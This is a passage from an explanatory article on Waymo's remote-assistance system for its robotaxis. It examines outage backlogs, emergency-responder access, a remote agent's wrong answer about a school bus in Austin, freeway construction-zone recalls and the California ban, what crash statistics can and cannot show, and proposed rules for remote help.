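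This should work better than hiring agents for a rare surge, because it removes the requests that caused the backlog. Its effect on safety at junctions is less clear. The check mostly caused delay if agents nearly always answered that the car could go, but if they sometimes prevented a mistake, the car now has to avoid that mistake without them. Markey asked what share of sessions changed a car's driving plan, which would help settle this, but Waymo kept that figure confidential too.

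Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, its training for hotline staff and its system for deciding which problems to handle first. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives wouldn't say how many staff it had added or how many cars each agent covers. Jain said the agents' location had played no part in the delays. This is plausible, because a signal from the Philippines takes only a fraction of a second longer and the cars were waiting for minutes. It is more likely that too few agents were available.

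Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that two experts on driverless cars, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, want operators to meet additional permit requirements as their fleets grow. The power cut supports their case, because Waymo's confirmation check had been harmless with fewer cars, and the company did not discover that it no longer scaled until the streets were already full.

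### When police and firefighters have to move the car

Stranded cars were a problem before the power cut. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a set of slides from August 2023, officials from the City & County of San Francisco argued that eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot are much faster than the substitutes driverless-car companies offer. A police officer can wave a human driver out of the way in seconds, but with an empty car the officer may first have to find a phone number, reach the company and explain which car is in the way.

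Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in the city's fire department, told the March hearing that crews can't always reach Waymo by phone and that its remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car. Firefighters then have to move it themselves. During the power cut, Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. Its roadside staff and tow trucks collected the others. Even one blocked fire engine can matter more than hundreds of late taxi rides, and crews also lose time when they wait on hold or drive around a stalled car.

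The day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Situations like this are the best argument for giving helpers some direct control, as Tesla does. Remote driving at walking pace, with a police officer beside the car, may be less dangerous than leaving the car where it is. But it requires an available helper and a working connection, and both can be scarce in a disaster.

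### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

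An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo asked an agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind did the same, but nobody was hit.

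The car had detected the problem, stopped in time and contacted a person. Only the fifth premise failed, but that turned a correct decision into an illegal and dangerous one. The outcome would have been better if the car had failed to contact anyone and had stayed where it was.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the answer, because the bus was stationary and its stop arms were still extended when the car drove off. The agent was in the United States, so this case provides no evidence against the overseas centres. Another possibility is that the question was badly designed. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a single "No" doesn't show which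 part the agent meant.

Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe suggestions, but this car didn't. If the lane ahead was clear, as it may have been, a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stop. The danger was that children might cross the road a moment later. The car's own checks can therefore catch a suggested path that leads into a wall, but they offer little protection against false information.

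A mistaken "No" could have killed a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that allows a car to pass what might be a school bus, or keep the car stopped until its own sensors detect that the stop arms have folded back. Either rule would delay cars, but only near vehicles that resemble school buses.

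One error doesn't show how often agents are wrong. Waymo says it measures how many of their answers are correct, but it has not published the results. It also says that an agent who makes a mistake must be retrained before answering live requests again. Wrong answers may not be the main cause of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025, a month before this incident, to update the software involved. The NTSB is also investigating a case from March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, began examining whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review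 took place after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025. By the following spring, some of its cars were driving between cones into closed lanes where road crews were working. Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* lists one such incident on April 11, five in Phoenix on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 cars.

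The service resumed in July after a software update. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them. Officers had to block the Waymo with their cars.

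On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other unusual road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

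On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, and Waymo had finished that update on November 6. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's summary of the filings, reports 4,488 affected cars and eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9.

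### Whether the cars asked for help

The recall notice gives the best indication of what happened in the spring incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that, according to the notice, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The notice describes cars entering these zones and driving "at speed", and its explanation doesn't mention a request for help, or a late or wrong answer.

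Neither of the two causes in the notice would lead a car to ask for help. If the software doesn't recognise a closure, nothing prompts it to treat the situation as ambiguous. If it detects the cones but gives more weight to avoiding another hazard, it may still choose the closed lane with confidence. In both cases, the first premise fails because the uncertainty signal stays low when the car is about to make a mistake.

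The November incidents fit the same pattern, but Waymo has not explained them as clearly. The public accounts don't mention any contact between the three cars on Route 101 and an agent. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the traffic break, but a car could still have contacted an agent. A car that keeps trying to overtake police vehicles, at one point with its turn signal on, doesn't appear to be waiting for advice. The cars most likely did not recognise the problem, but only Waymo's records could confirm this.

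The recall about hand signals may involve a similar failure. AutoSpies describes a crash on May 8 in which a Waymo correctly stopped for an officer. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would remember the instruction to stop. The car could have asked an agent whether the officer was still holding traffic, but only if its software had treated losing sight of the officer as a reason for doubt.

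Hiring more agents or speeding up their connections wouldn't have prevented these errors. While the ban lasts, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. This human-gated arrangement suits the problem, but it gives up the main economic advantage of a driverless car. Waymo can return to robot-gated help on freeways only after its software is better at recognising closures, or at least at detecting when something about the road is unusual.

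### What crash statistics can show

On the available evidence, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The data end in January 2025, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Waymo has since claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes with injuries, as quoted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

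A crash rate is a better measure of how safely each car drives than a crash total. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

Neither the rate nor the comparison with human drivers shows whether asking for help makes the cars safer. The comparison covers the whole service, including the sensors, the driving software, the choice of roads and the decision to suspend rides in bad conditions. Suppose human drivers have ten injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have two. The reduction is 80% whether the cars would have had two, three or six crashes without their helpers, and it is still 80% if a helper's wrong answer caused one of the two crashes.

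Researchers also can't compare cars that ask often with cars that ask rarely, because the help rates are missing. Even with those rates, they would have to allow for the fact that cars ask more often in difficult places, which could make help appear to cause the crashes that happen there. The random-asking control would be reckless on a public road, because some cars would go without help when they most needed it. Waymo has two options that put no one at extra risk. It could record what each car would have done on its own before an answer arrives, then use simulation to estimate where that choice would have led. It could also send some requests to two agents to see how often they disagree.

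Crash statistics also leave out most of the failures described above. The school-bus error and the reported incidents in closed freeway lanes caused no collisions. A car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes doesn't appear in a crash rate either, even if the delay harms the patient. Remote help might therefore make the public much safer or less safe with little change in crash rates.

### Rules for remote help

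The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. The closest substitute is a voluntary best practice that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published in 2023. It defines remote assistance as information or advice, with the vehicle responsible for how it moves, and includes guidance on training. In 2025, TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the best practice. The school-bus error happened soon afterwards, so following the best practice doesn't guarantee a right answer in every case.

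Senator Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote helpers work, their qualifications and the transmission delay between them and the vehicle (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It would also require companies to report on their use of remote help, which looks like the most useful provision. A limit on transmission delays would not have helped cars that waited minutes for a free agent, and a ban on overseas centres would not have excluded the agent in Michigan. Regulators could learn much more from the number of requests per mile, the longest waits and the share of wrong answers.

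California has gone further than the federal government. In April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict part of a company's service, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving, and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. A separate state law, AB 1777, required companies to provide a phone line by July 1, 2026 on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in the power cut waited more than 50 minutes. But the 30-second rule doesn't cover requests from the cars, so a company could comply while its cars were still waiting for help at dark junctions.

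The Public Utilities Commission already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more when a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo usually treats its figures as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld its numbers for the power cut as trade secrets. Waymo released them three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality for its regular reports. Even if those reports were public, they would cover only requests that left a car stuck for at least two minutes. The school-bus question would not appear in them if the agent answered sooner, because even a wrong answer gets the car moving again.
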